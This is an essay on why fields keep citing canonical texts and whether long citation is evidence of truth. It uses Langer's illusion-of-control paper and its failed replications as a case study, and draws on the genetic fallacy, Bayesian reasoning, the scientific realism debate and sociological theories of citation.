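# Why fields keep citing canonical texts, and whether long citation tracks truth

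## What a canonical text is and what a citation to it can mean

A canonical text is a work that a field treats as a standard reference long after newer work on the same matter exists. Ellen Langer's 1975 paper on the illusion of control has that standing in psychology and in research on gambling. Decades of citations do not by themselves show that such a work is right, because people may cite it for other reasons. At least one famous statement in Langer's paper seems to be false, although the paper is still cited.

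### The lottery ticket experiment

Langer studied how people behave in games of pure chance. *The Illusion of Control* defines the illusion as expecting a probability of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer expected people to show this illusion when a game of chance included features of skilled activity, such as choice or competition.

Langer ran six studies, and the second became the famous one. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes how office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player's picture on it. Twenty-seven of them picked their card from an array. The experimenter handed cards to another 26, pairing each person with one of the choosers. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked how much they would sell their tickets back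 for. Choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. The usual reading is that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected this effect to be robust. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, people either picked or were given an option in a small lottery, then rated their chances or bet on them. Picking made no difference. In the first experiment, choosers rated their chances at an average of 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and non-choosers 5.45. In the third, both groups bet 21 of their 50 cents. The measures could detect a difference, because in a later experiment where some numbers did have better odds, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

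Klusowski and colleagues did find a small effect when they asked for percentages. One of three identical boxes held a dollar, and choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance of holding it on average, while non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. Most people in these experiments gave their box exactly the chance it had, so a minority produced the whole difference. The last two experiments therefore asked some participants for estimates before anyone had selected a box. Some people already believed, wrongly, that a particular box was more likely to hold the dollar, and those who were allowed to choose took that box because of this belief.

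A replication tests an earlier finding again with independent evidence. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, by Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, uses "direct replication" for a study that keeps the original design and analysis, while a conceptual replication changes some relevant feature of the study.

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, class the 2021 experiments as conceptual replications. Nobody in the 17 experiments sold back a football card, so Langer's $8.67 may well be an accurate record of what her office workers asked for. Klusowski and colleagues dispute what that figure means, since choosers may have asked for more money because they liked the player on the card or dreaded selling a ticket that then won. Monson and colleagues repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people and also found no effect of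 choice. Among people who chose a box, 22.0% gave the boxes unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who received one at random.

There were warnings before 2021. In *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Gelman (2015) pointed to a 1995 article in which Kühberger and three co-authors reported four failed attempts to reproduce the effect. They also wrote that most textbooks mentioned the illusion, although the literature on social psychology and decision theory contained no replication of Langer's second study.

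Researchers have nevertheless kept citing the original. In an article accepted in June 2020, Klusowski and colleagues put Langer's paper at more than 5,000 citations on Google Scholar. By November 2024 Monson and colleagues put it at over 7,000. The only count at hand for the 2021 replication comes from the Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, an undated exchange about Jordan Dworkin's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?*, which IFP published at the end of October 2025. *Back and Forth* gives the replication 42 citations in four years and the original about 200 a year. The figure for the original may be low, since a rise from 5,000 to 7,000 in under five years would mean more than 400 a year. On either figure, the original draws around twenty times as many citations a year as the replication, or more.

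### Persistence, acceptance and truth

Langer's paper is an example of citation persistence, as authors still cite it well past the age at which they stop citing most works in the field. Dworkin's rule of thumb, quoted by the Good Science Project, is that an average paper collects about 2.5% of its lifetime citations in the first year, 7.5% in the second and 12% in each of the next three, so it has almost half of them by the sixth year. Citations to Langer's paper, however, grew considerably in its fourth and fifth decades.

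Persistence can be measured by counting citations, but canonical status is less precisely defined and need not begin at publication. Connell (1997), in *Why Is Classical Theory Classical?*, describes a canon as "a privileged set of texts, whose interpretation and reinterpretation defines a field". Her example is sociology, where Émile Durkheim's *Rules of Sociological Method* became required reading only half a century after it appeared. She also points out that most quantitative sociology proceeds without reference to the canonical theorists, despite their prestige. So a text can be canonical for a discipline even if many of its working researchers do not use it.

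A retained claim is a specific statement in an old text that the field still accepts. A field can keep one statement from a paper and drop another. Gambling researchers still hold that many gamblers believe they can influence chance outcomes, and Clark and Wohl report robust associations between such beliefs and disordered gambling. But researchers no longer have good grounds for holding that the mere act of choosing produces the belief. A field can also retain a claim that isn't true. The claim about choosing was clearly a retained claim before 2021. Klusowski and colleagues quote a 2012 edition of an influential textbook in which Elliot Aronson calls the illusion of control powerful and says it is no surprise that most state lotteries let people select their own numbers.

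Citation tracks truth if authors cite true claims for longer than comparable false ones, and if they change how they cite a claim after somebody shows it to be false. Both conditions concern patterns across many claims, so one case cannot settle whether they hold.

### What a text can supply

The gap between 200 citations a year and ten would be damning only if the people citing Langer's paper 200 times a year were relying on the claim that failed. Perhaps they are, but the paper also contains other things they could be citing.

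The paper first contains factual claims, some much broader than others. A narrow one is that, among 53 office workers in the 1970s, one group asked for $8.67 and another for $1.96. A much broader one, which the later experiments undermine, is that choosing makes people in general feel more likely to win. Other claims in the paper have not had the same test. In the sixth study, some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned them all at once. When Langer then offered a swap into a lottery with clearly better odds, 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second. The 2021 experiments don't bear on this result, because it concerns involvement rather than choice.

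Langer also predicts in the abstract that competition, choice, familiarity and involvement would each make people too confident in chance situations, and she reports that all six studies supported this. A prediction is true or false like any other claim, but its author commits to it before seeing the evidence.

A method, unlike a finding, cannot be true or false, so an author who cites Langer for the design is not vouching for the result. Langer let some people pick a ticket, gave tickets to others, and compared how the two groups valued them. Klusowski and colleagues used a version of this procedure to argue against Langer's conclusion. The procedure is arguably poorly suited to its purpose, since a selling price reflects liking and fear of regret as well as confidence.

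The same goes for Langer's definition. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, a later article on gambling, cites her for the wording and then lists rival definitions from other researchers, some of which are based on superstitious behaviour rather than misjudged odds. A field may have good reason to replace a definition, for example because it is vague or groups things that do not belong together. Experiments can refute the claim that something in the world fits a definition, or that a particular cause brings it about, but not the definition itself.

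Finally, a text can supply a question. Langer's chapter *The illusion of control*, a version of the work that Cambridge University Press put online in 2013, opens by observing that skill and luck are easy to tell apart in principle and that nobody yet fully understands how closely they are connected. Clark and Wohl think the psychological mechanisms behind the illusion "remain elusive" after more than four decades. Researchers who cite the paper as the origin of their problem are making a historical statement that stays correct whatever the answer turns out to be.

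Only the factual claims and predictions in a canonical text can be true or false, so whether citation tracks truth is a question only about them. A citation count does not separate citations to these claims and predictions from citations to the text's other contents.

### Why the citations might continue

A claim may keep being cited because it held up, and this explanation is less absurd for Langer than the story so far suggests. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they wonder whether the 2021 paper's target was a straw man. In their view, people who pick their own lottery numbers pick birthdays, or avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already believe that some numbers are special. Choice is then one of several things that can amplify an almost magical belief that there is more to the game than chance, which they consider close to what Langer thought.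 This defence saves the illusion largely by giving up the finding that made it famous. A closely related claim has done better. In a companion paper of the same year, Langer and Jane Roth reported that early wins in a game of chance affect people's sense of control. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of that paper, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, and one with mixed results.

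Another explanation is that people accept and repeat the claim on the authority of its source. When Gelman asked himself why he had believed Langer so readily, the first reason he listed was that the article appeared in a classic collection edited by Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. He had called the book the best edited collection since the New Testament. We need a separate argument to decide whether such an origin is any evidence for a claim, or whether relying on it commits the genetic fallacy (judging a claim by its source when the source has no bearing on its truth).

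Citing the text may also serve a social or teaching purpose. The other reasons on Gelman's list were that the article is well written, tells a convincing story and rings true, and the first two are what a lecturer wants from an example. Clark and Wohl describe early gambling studies as a field looking to establish itself, which took inspiration from Langer's work although none of her studies had recruited real-world gamblers as a group. In sociology, Connell cites some commentators' view that the classics are mainly symbolic and provide "rituals of solidarity" for the profession.

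These explanations can all be true at once. A lecturer may assign the paper because students enjoy it, trust it because Kahneman and his co-editors reprinted it, and be right that gamblers overrate their control. Different authors can also cite it for different reasons. It is hard to tell from citation counts which explanations are correct, because they all predict that the paper will keep being cited.

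### Two tests

The most direct way to separate truth from authority and usefulness as reasons for lasting citation is to follow true and false claims of similar prominence for a few decades. The claims could, for instance, come from the same journals and years and have similar early citation counts. If the true claims stay cited longer, truth has something to do with persistence. If both groups fade at the same rate, authority and usefulness probably explain most of the persistence. The claims need to be matched because a paper that starts with a large audience may keep it for reasons unrelated to merit, and comparing famous true claims with obscure false ones would mostly measure fame.

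It is hard to judge which claims are false without looking at their citations, and a single failed replication is an imperfect guide. Davis-Stober (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, reports Daniele Fanelli's argument that even a properly working field should expect some studies not to replicate, because methods, treatments and populations change over time. Langer's office workers and the online participants of 2021, for example, were different people in different circumstances. The case against the claim about choosing is stronger than a failed replication alone, because Klusowski and colleagues also showed what produces the small effect that remains.

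The other test compares citations to a work before and after it is refuted. Citations to most papers decline with age whether or not anyone refutes them, so the refuted work should be compared with uncontradicted papers of the same age and earlier popularity. It also helps to know why later authors cite the work. Some cite it to reject it, which is how citation ought to respond to a refutation, and others cite it only for its definition, which the refutation does not affect. A flat citation count after a refutation is therefore a bad sign only to the extent that the citations rely on the refuted claim.

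Langer's paper offers a rough trial of this test. In the Good Science Project exchange, Dworkin suggests that the 2021 replication came too late to affect citations of a paper that hundreds of others were citing every year, and that a replication in 1996 might have done so. But the failed experiments that Gelman dates to 1995 were close to such a replication, and the citations grew anyway. This is only weak evidence against Dworkin's suggestion, because the four experiments appeared in a single article, which allowed that the effect might exist and be highly volatile, a much milder conclusion than the 2021 verdict. Finding out how often replications change citing in general would take studies that follow many papers.

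Even clear results on both tests would not show whether authority or usefulness explains long citation, since both predict that false claims can last as long as true ones. To distinguish them, researchers must either find out what authors were using their citations for, by reading the surrounding sentences or asking them, or run an experiment that changes the name on a paper but not its content.

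## Whether a claim's origin or survival is evidence that it is true

Gelman believed Langer's result partly because he had come across it in a book that Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky edited. Their choice to include it may be some evidence that it is true, because they knew the subject and presumably tried to leave out papers they thought were wrong. Logic teachers often warn students against this sort of reason, since who reprinted a paper has no effect on how people feel about lottery tickets. Anyone who treats fifty years of citations as evidence for a claim also needs to explain how authors' decisions to cite it are connected to whether it is true.

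### Origins and reasons

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by an irrelevant origin. The philosopher Maarten Boudry credits the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA). Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, cites their 1934 logic textbook for the original, fairly narrow meaning, which was confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. For example, the order in which scientists thought of a theory's parts need not be the order in which those parts support each other.

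Later textbooks broadened the term "genetic fallacy", but they disagree about how far. Some apply it to any judgment based on a claim's origin, while others apply it only to rejections. Klement points out that one textbook author, Morris Engel, does both. Engel defines the fallacy as an attempt to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, then explains that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability, which would also rule out defending an idea by praising its source. With canonical texts, people are probably more often tempted to accept a claim because of its source than to reject it.

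Four years after Cohen and Nagel's textbook, Hans Reichenbach supplied the terms philosophers still use for this distinction. His "context of discovery" covers how someone came to hold a belief, a matter for psychologists, sociologists and historians, while his "context of justification" covers how well the evidence supports it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) repeats Reichenbach's example of a physicist who finds a theorem one way and presents it to the public in another, rebuilding the argument so readers can see how the facts support it. Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating items from the context of discovery as if they belonged to the context of justification.

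Philosophers had separated the generation of new knowledge from its validation in the nineteenth century, before Reichenbach did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. But Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, gives Reichenbach's 1938 book a leading part in making the distinction canonical. Ronald Giere, whom Ward quotes, suspects that the distinction mattered to Reichenbach partly because it made a scientist's being Jewish irrelevant to whether a hypothesis was valid. Even if Giere is right about Reichenbach's motive, we still have to decide whether the distinction is sound.

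The contexts of discovery and justification can overlap. A clunking noise may cause a driver to believe that the car needs servicing and also be a good reason to believe it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, reports Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the useful core of the distinction is the difference between describing and evaluating. On this reading, a historian can describe how Langer's paper gathered its citations, and anyone can then ask whether the same process would have treated a false claim differently.

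### When an origin bears on truth

Klement describes several ways to argue from a belief's origin to its truth without committing a fallacy. In the simplest, the premise is that the belief was caused partly by the fact that makes it true. If the cat's being on the mat is part of what made someone believe it is there, then the belief is true. The argument is valid but a little circular, since nobody can establish that the cat's position caused the belief without first establishing where the cat is.

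Another form relies on the process that produced the belief. If a process yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, a belief it produced is probably true. Klement's example is looking at a medium-sized object in broad daylight from a few feet away, with good eyesight. An editor's selection of papers could also be such a process, but we would need to know how the editor's earlier selections had fared. Gelman's high opinion of the book isn't quite evidence of this kind, because he admired it before he knew that one of its well-known findings was in trouble.

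These arguments work much better for supporting a belief than for attacking it. Suppose someone formed a belief by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Learning this removes a reason for the belief, but it gives no reason to think the belief false, because the toy is right about half the time. To argue from a belief's bad origin that it is false, a critic has to show either that the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, or that the fact that makes the belief false also caused it. Klement's example of the second is a set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. He thinks such cases are rare, though he allows that teenagers who are determined to contradict their parents on everything may be using an anti-reliable method.

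The eight-ball is right half the time only because it answers yes-or-no questions. A random guess at a precise figure is almost always wrong, and Klement concedes something similar about astrologers who predict someone's life in great detail. It is safer to say that learning that a claim has a worthless origin returns it to the probability it had without that origin. That probability may be fairly high for a vague claim about human overconfidence and very low for a forecast with a specific date.

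How much a claim's origin matters also depends on the other evidence for it. In the Blog of the APA, Boudry gives the example of public smoking bans, which Nazi Germany introduced first, as the tobacco industry later liked to point out. The industry's argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Boudry contrasts this with the Ouija board, whose users believe that spirits move the cup. Once we know that the users push it themselves with tiny muscle movements they don't notice, we have very little reason left to believe that spirits are involved. He concludes that a belief's causal history becomes irrelevant only when we have a rock-solid independent justification for the belief.

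Yudkowsky, in *The Genetic Fallacy*, takes much the same view. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that origin no longer matters because experiments have since established the structure. Without such evidence, Yudkowsky thinks we should pay attention to sources, and he uses Hal Finney's term "genetic heuristic" for doing so properly. He also warns against reversing the claims of a discredited source, since a bad source is a reason to think again but does not make the opposite true. By this reasoning, the reputation of Langer's paper and its editors was a reasonable guide while nobody had rigorously tested the claim about choosing, but a poor one once Klusowski and colleagues had published their experiments.

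### From being cited to being true

We usually have to guess what caused a belief, and Klement's more interesting arguments allow for this. He starts from the fact that somebody believes something, infers that the best explanation is a reliable process or a chain of causes leading back to the fact believed, and concludes that the belief is true. He calls this self-referential abduction ("abduction" means reasoning to the best explanation). Writing in 2002, for example, he was sure that the 2004 Olympics would take place in Athens, though he supposed that he might not remember how he knew. He knew that he didn't pick up such beliefs at random, and the likeliest explanation was that he had read it in a newspaper or something similar, so he could reassure himself that it was probably true.

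"Authors still cite it, so it is probably true" has the same form, with a whole field in place of one philosopher. The first step is that authors have cited a claim for decades. The second is that they have probably done so because the claim is true, since the field would otherwise have dropped it. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which assumes that the authors accept the claim, rather than citing the paper for a definition or a method. It also assumes that their acceptance responds to evidence, so that somebody would have tested the claim, and others would have heard of the result and changed what they wrote.

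We can also think of a citation as a kind of testimony, in which an author vouches for what an earlier author wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute among philosophers about when we may believe what people tell us. One camp requires positive reasons to think that the speaker is reliable, and the other allows us to believe people unless we have reason for doubt. A student who takes a much-cited claim on trust is more easily justified on the second view. But both camps agree that good reasons to think the testimony false or unreliable remove the justification, so the dispute makes little difference to anyone who knows about the failed experiments.

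One objection in that dispute also applies to citation. If I check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I will eventually have to ask Alice again or find a fourth person. A literature has this problem when each author takes a claim from the previous one, so a claim may have thousands of citations even though only one person ever checked the evidence. Reliability also varies by subject. We would trust a friend about their taste in music more readily than about politics. Similarly, a field may be very good at noticing that an instrument doesn't work, because people try to use it, but much worse at noticing that a textbook effect doesn't exist.

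A critic can defeat an argument from the best explanation just by offering a better explanation. Klement illustrates this with an argument he doesn't endorse, that the widespread belief in the Gospel story is best explained by the events having happened. A critic may reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. If the critic is right, the argument fails, but the events may still have happened. Similarly, showing that authors cite a founder out of deference, or because the paper makes a good lecture, removes one argument for the founder's claim. Concluding from this that the claim is false would be the genetic fallacy in its traditional form.

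Inferring that a claim is true from its origin or survival can be reasonable until new information undermines the inference. A man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store is probably going to buy something, but if he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, he probably isn't. Similarly, long citation may be some reason for confidence in a study if we know nothing else, but learning that hardly anyone tried to replicate the study can undermine that confidence.

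Klement's forms are somewhat crude for this purpose, because they require us to pick a best explanation. Authors may cite a claim partly because it is true and partly out of habit, and it isn't obvious which explanation is better. It is easier to ask how much more often true claims stay cited than false ones.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 claims were prominent forty years ago and half of them are true, so a claim picked at random has a 0.5 probability of being true. Suppose also that 60% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones are still cited today. That makes 300 true claims and 250 false ones, so a claim that is still cited has a probability of 300/550, or about 0.545, of being true. In this example, continued citation is very weak evidence that a claim is true.

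Now suppose that authors are much better at dropping false claims, and only 10% of those are still cited. The true claims do exactly as well as before. There are now 300 true survivors and 50 false ones, and the probability rises to 300/350, or about 0.857. In symbols, this is Bayes' theorem:

P(true | cited) = P(true) × P(cited | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(cited | true) + P(false) × P(cited | false)]

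The two cases differ only in what happens to false claims. We could learn exactly how often a field's true classics survive and still not know whether survival is evidence of truth. The table adds two more cases and shows what to conclude when authors stop citing a claim.

| True claims still cited | False claims still cited | Probability of truth if still cited | Probability of truth if no longer cited |
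|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.444 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.857 | 0.308 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.583 |

In the first row, social factors fully explain the citations. Authors would have cited the claim just as much if it had been false, so their citing it is no evidence that it is true. The last row is the anti-reliable case, where long citation counts slightly against a claim. This could happen if a field absorbed its true ideas so thoroughly that nobody cited a source for them, while people kept citing the false ones to argue about them. The right-hand column shows that a forgotten claim may well be true, even in the third row, where authors are good at dropping false ones.

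The starting probability also matters. If only one in five of the original claims was true, survival would raise a claim's probability of being true from 0.2 to 0.23 in the second row and to 0.6 in the third. A field that begins with many false claims can therefore have a canon that is much more reliable than its average paper but still wrong 40% of the time.

A large number of citations can make up for a weak connection with truth only if the citations are independent. In the second row, a true claim is 1.2 times as likely to survive as a false one. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, multiplied together, would favour truth by a factor of about 6.2, slightly better than the third row. If nine authors copied their reference from the tenth, the ten citations amount to one piece of evidence, which may be weak.

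Direct tests usually matter far more than persistence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we give Langer's claim about choosing a starting probability of 0.5, and that results like those of 2021 are twenty times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The experiments alone lower the probability to just under 0.05. Adding persistence at the strength of the second row raises it to just under 0.06.

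### Theories that worked and were false

Citation is a fairly indirect sign of truth, so perhaps a text deserves credit for something more concrete, such as correct predictions. Philosophers of science have long argued about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the modern dispute to Paris in the 1890s, when public intellectuals spoke of the "bankruptcy of science" because its theories kept collapsing. Tolstoy expected later generations to see some of his century's science much as his contemporaries saw medieval scholasticism.

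Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Their main argument has the same form as Klement's. Science makes successful predictions, which would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth, so they are probably near it.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of twelve theories that in his view were successful and well confirmed, although their central terms referred to nothing that exists. The list includes theories about the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston that burning materials were thought to give off, the caloric fluid that was thought to make things hot, and the ether in which light waves were thought to travel. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, explaining a variety of things and making predictions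 that people confirmed. Ether is his best case. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light made the absurd-sounding prediction that the shadow of a round disc would have a bright spot in the middle, and observers found the spot.

Laudan also gave examples of the reverse, unsuccessful theories about things that exist. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned the atomic theory because it worked so badly, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents fared badly for some thirty years before geologists accepted a much-modified version. These theories are historical counterparts of the true claims in the right-hand column of the table.

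It is less clear how much this proves about today's theories. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose terms we still accept, there were half a dozen whose terms we don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably questions where that ratio comes from and how theories should be counted. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, a chapter of a 1999 book, Psillos proposes a stricter test of success. A theory must predict something its author didn't use in building it, as Newton's theory did with the tides, and it must belong to a mature discipline. This test excludes the ancient theory of bodily humours and a few others, but Psillos concedes that it doesn't exclude caloric or the ether, which need a different reply.

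### The parts that did the work

His reply, which Philip Kitcher developed independently in a somewhat different form, is that only some parts of an old theory produced its successful predictions, while other parts were idle. If scientists kept the productive parts and dropped the idle ones, we can explain why false theories succeeded and still treat success as a sign that the parts responsible for it are true. In the terms used for canonical texts, a theory can be dead while some of its claims are retained claims.

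Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have each compiled a newer list of theories that made impressive predictions despite being false, and both include Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule. But chemists kept the ring, which is the part Yudkowsky uses as his example of a claim whose origin no longer matters.

Psillos proposes a test for which parts of a theory were responsible for its successful predictions. A hypothesis is indispensable to a prediction if the rest of the theory cannot yield the prediction without it and no other available hypothesis could take its place. The substitute has to be a serious one, which rules out a hypothesis contrived by writing the prediction into it. He applies the test to caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the correct law for the speed of sound in air by assuming that the air exchanges no heat with its surroundings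 as the sound passes. Laplace believed in caloric, but his derivation did not need heat to be a fluid, and physicists kept the law after they abandoned caloric.

Kitcher's version separates "working posits", which the theory's explanations actually use, from "presuppositional posits", which apparently have to exist if those explanations are to be true. He puts the ether in the second group. Psillos objects that Kitcher draws this distinction in hindsight, since the posits Kitcher finds dispensable are simply the ones scientists later abandoned.

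The same complaint threatens Psillos's argument, as he knows. The philosopher Kyle Stanford pressed it in 2006, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. We use present-day science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success. On Stanford's account, the two lists would therefore match whether or not realism were correct, so their agreement is not evidence for realism. This is Klement's kind of counterargument, a rival explanation that removes the support for a conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

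Psillos answers that we don't need hindsight, because the scientists of the time made the distinction themselves. Antoine Lavoisier, Laplace and Sadi Carnot treated some parts of the caloric theory, including the material fluid, as speculative, and the parts they believed tended to survive.

That would be a good answer if scientists could reliably tell which parts of their theories were indispensable. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford, 2003) gives three cases in which a scientist thought something indispensable that his successors did without. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some material substance on the way, so light needed a material ether. August Weismann argued that hereditary material must differ from one kind of cell to another, because identical material could never produce different cells. Lavoisier, one of the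 scientists on whom Psillos relies, wrote that it was difficult to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, very subtle fluid.

Stanford uses these examples to argue directly against a theory about what words like "ether" refer to, but they also weaken the claim that scientists can identify in advance which parts of a theory are responsible for its success. The three cases show that an author's opinion of what is essential is not a safe guide, though they are too few to establish how often eminent scientists get this wrong.

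Returning to the matter in 2009, Psillos argued that whether a theory succeeded is a separate question from whether anyone replaced it, so we can analyze an old derivation without looking at what came later. This seems right for derivations, since nothing in modern physics changes which premises Laplace needed. It is much less help with an essay, or with a psychology paper whose conclusions rest loosely on six studies, because there is no derivation to analyze and we fall back on judging what the text was "really" about.

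### What a check has to fix in advance

Whether Langer's paper held up depends on whether we test the broad claim about overrating control or the narrow claim about choosing. Clark and Wohl defend the broad claim, which may be a fair reading of Langer, but they did so after the narrow claim had failed, when it was much easier to see which reading would save the paper.

To check a text fairly, we therefore have to choose which claims to check before anyone looks up how they turned out. The best way is to take them in the text's own words and by a rule, such as every prediction in the abstract or every statement that the author argues for at length. This includes the claims that nobody quotes any more, which a sympathetic reader would forget. We also have to decide which claims are central, using the text itself and what early readers took from it. Authors' statements about what their argument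 cannot do without are worth recording, but given the cases of Maxwell and Lavoisier, we should treat them as further claims to check.

A checker should also decide beforehand how far off a claim can be and still count as roughly right. For a forecast, that could be a number of years either side of the date. Laudan complained that realists spoke of "approximate truth" without defining it. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg once suggested that realists could say "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Stanford objects that this preserves the word's reference but concedes that the theory was badly wrong about what the word referred to. Readers can defend old texts in a similar way, since they can usually find some modern idea that resembles what the author wrote.

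The checker must also decide what counts as evidence, and a text's fame cannot count. If we call a claim true because the field accepts it, then our finding that the field keeps citing true claims is circular. Expert opinion can count where the experts can point to tests, but many claims have never been properly tested. Those should be marked "undecided", because listing them as survivors would treat a lack of testing as evidence for the text.

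A list of which famous texts are right or wrong cannot show by itself that citation tracks truth. It must be compared with a matched list, drawn up by the same rule, of works that authors have stopped citing.

This is difficult for a famous text, because anyone competent to list its claims probably already knows which ones people still repeat. Having one person draw up the list and another judge it helps a little. Publishing the selection rule helps more, because readers who doubt the list can apply the rule to the same text and see whether they get the same claims.

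## Social and teaching reasons for citing founders

Long citation is good evidence for a claim only if authors stop citing false claims much sooner than true ones. Whether they do depends on why they cite, which sociologists have argued about since the 1960s. Their theories make different predictions about a paper like Langer's, whose best-known claim came into serious doubt 46 years after publication.

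### Debts and persuasion

Norman Kaplan thought that scientists cite each other mainly to acknowledge debts, though he admitted in *The norms of citation behavior* (1965) that nobody knew much about the norms authors follow in practice. He took this view from the sociologist Robert Merton, who had argued in 1942 that scientists hold themselves to four norms. Nicolaisen, in *Citation Analysis*, lists these as communism, universalism, disinterestedness and organized skepticism. Communism here means that findings belong to the whole scientific community.

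This norm makes recognition hard to secure, because scientists get credit for an idea by publishing it, but once they publish, someone else can use the idea and claim the credit. In *Taking the Measure of Science*, Cozzens (1981) describes Kaplan's account of how citation reduces this risk. If scientists informally agree to name the originator whenever they use an idea, the idea can be common property while its originator still gets recognition. Citing also reinforces the citing author's sense of indebtedness to a colleague.

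Kaplan didn't think everyone keeps to this agreement. He suspected that scientists cite themselves and their colleagues too much, and he noticed that reference lists are much shorter than a list of everything that influenced a paper would be. He also looked for explicit instructions on whom to cite and found none, so he guessed that scientists pass the rules on by word of mouth.

Quarrels over too few citations are decent evidence that working scientists care about credit and treat giving it as an unwritten rule. Cozzens reports that in research on opiate receptors, when a colleague felt cited too little, some scientists wrote to say that they did recognize the achievement. Such quarrels are weaker evidence about why people cite founders, because a founder like Durkheim, who died in 1917, cannot object to being left out.

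On Kaplan's account, authors owe a debt only for what they used. After the 2021 experiments, fewer authors should be building on Langer's claim about choosing, so citations to her for that claim should fall, and authors who learned of its problems from Klusowski and colleagues should cite them instead. Authors who borrow her definition or her design still owe her the same debt. Kaplan's theory therefore predicts a change in what people cite Langer for, though her total citations could stay fairly steady. The theory also has a gap, because an author who has never heard of the replication can sincerely acknowledge a debt to Langer for a false claim.

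The sociologist Nigel Gilbert proposed in 1977 that authors cite mainly to persuade. They have to convince readers that their results are new, important and true, which readers cannot tell from the results alone. In a mature field, people roughly agree on which publications are important and correct, so authors can support their own claims by citing those. They may also cite a paper that readers consider wrong in order to attack it, but they have little reason to cite one that readers consider trivial. Gilbert added that authors sometimes cite respected papers that have little connection to their own work, to "shine in their reflected glory".

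References can also show whose side an author is on. Gilbert, quoted in White's *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric* (2014), says that by choosing one set of papers over another, an author shows allegiance to the part of the scientific community that thinks those papers worth citing, whether for support or for attack.

If Gilbert is right, the effect of a refutation depends on what authors think their readers believe. Suppose an author has read the 2021 experiments but is writing for a marketing journal whose readers have not. Kaplan's account implies that this author should stop using the claim about choosing. Gilbert's implies that Langer's paper is still a good way to persuade those readers, unless a referee knows about the experiments. On Gilbert's account, we would expect citations to change first among specialists in judgment and gambling, and later in fields that borrow from them. Neither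 theory predicts how long this would take.

Cozzens raises a serious objection to Gilbert's theory that authors use citations to borrow respect from well-regarded works. Most cited papers receive only one or two citations, so most references do not go to works that a whole field respects, and the theory doesn't explain why authors choose them. The objection matters less for canonical texts, because readers recognize them. Gilbert's account of these texts includes a form of cumulative advantage, in which an early consensus produces the first citations and authors then cite the paper partly because it is already well known.

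Cozzens also derives a test from the theory. If authors cite famous papers for their respectability, references to famous papers should on average be less relevant to the surrounding argument than references to obscure ones. She thinks 1975 work by Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra gives this some support. Gilbert had already rejected such tests, arguing that the persuasive purpose of a reference is usually implicit and that someone who sorts citing sentences into types will probably miss it. He may be right, but that makes his theory rather hard to refute.

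Many authors may cite by reflex, with no purpose in mind. Cronin (1984), in *The Role and Significance of Citations in Scientific Communication*, thinks anecdotal evidence favours this idea, and he mentions a writer in 1970 who wondered whether giving references had become "an absurd convention". Authors who cite by habit would be slower to stop citing a refuted work than those who cite to acknowledge a debt or to persuade, because they don't reconsider the work before citing it again.

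### What else a classic does

Arthur Stinchcombe was less interested in references in general than in why sociologists keep returning to a few old books. In *Should Sociologists Forget Their Mothers and Fathers?* (1982), he distinguished six functions of the classics:

- A classic can be a touchstone, an example of excellent work that shows sociologists what to aim for.
- It can be a developmental task, which is difficult enough to make a student's thinking more complex.
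- It can be intellectual small change. An author who mentions Weber in the first footnote tells readers, very cheaply, which tradition the article belongs to.
- It can contain fundamental ideas from which more specialized work has branched off.
- It can supply hypotheses for routine research to test.
- It can take part in the rituals that hold a profession together.

Connell credits Stinchcombe with observing that referring to the classics has become a badge of membership in the profession.

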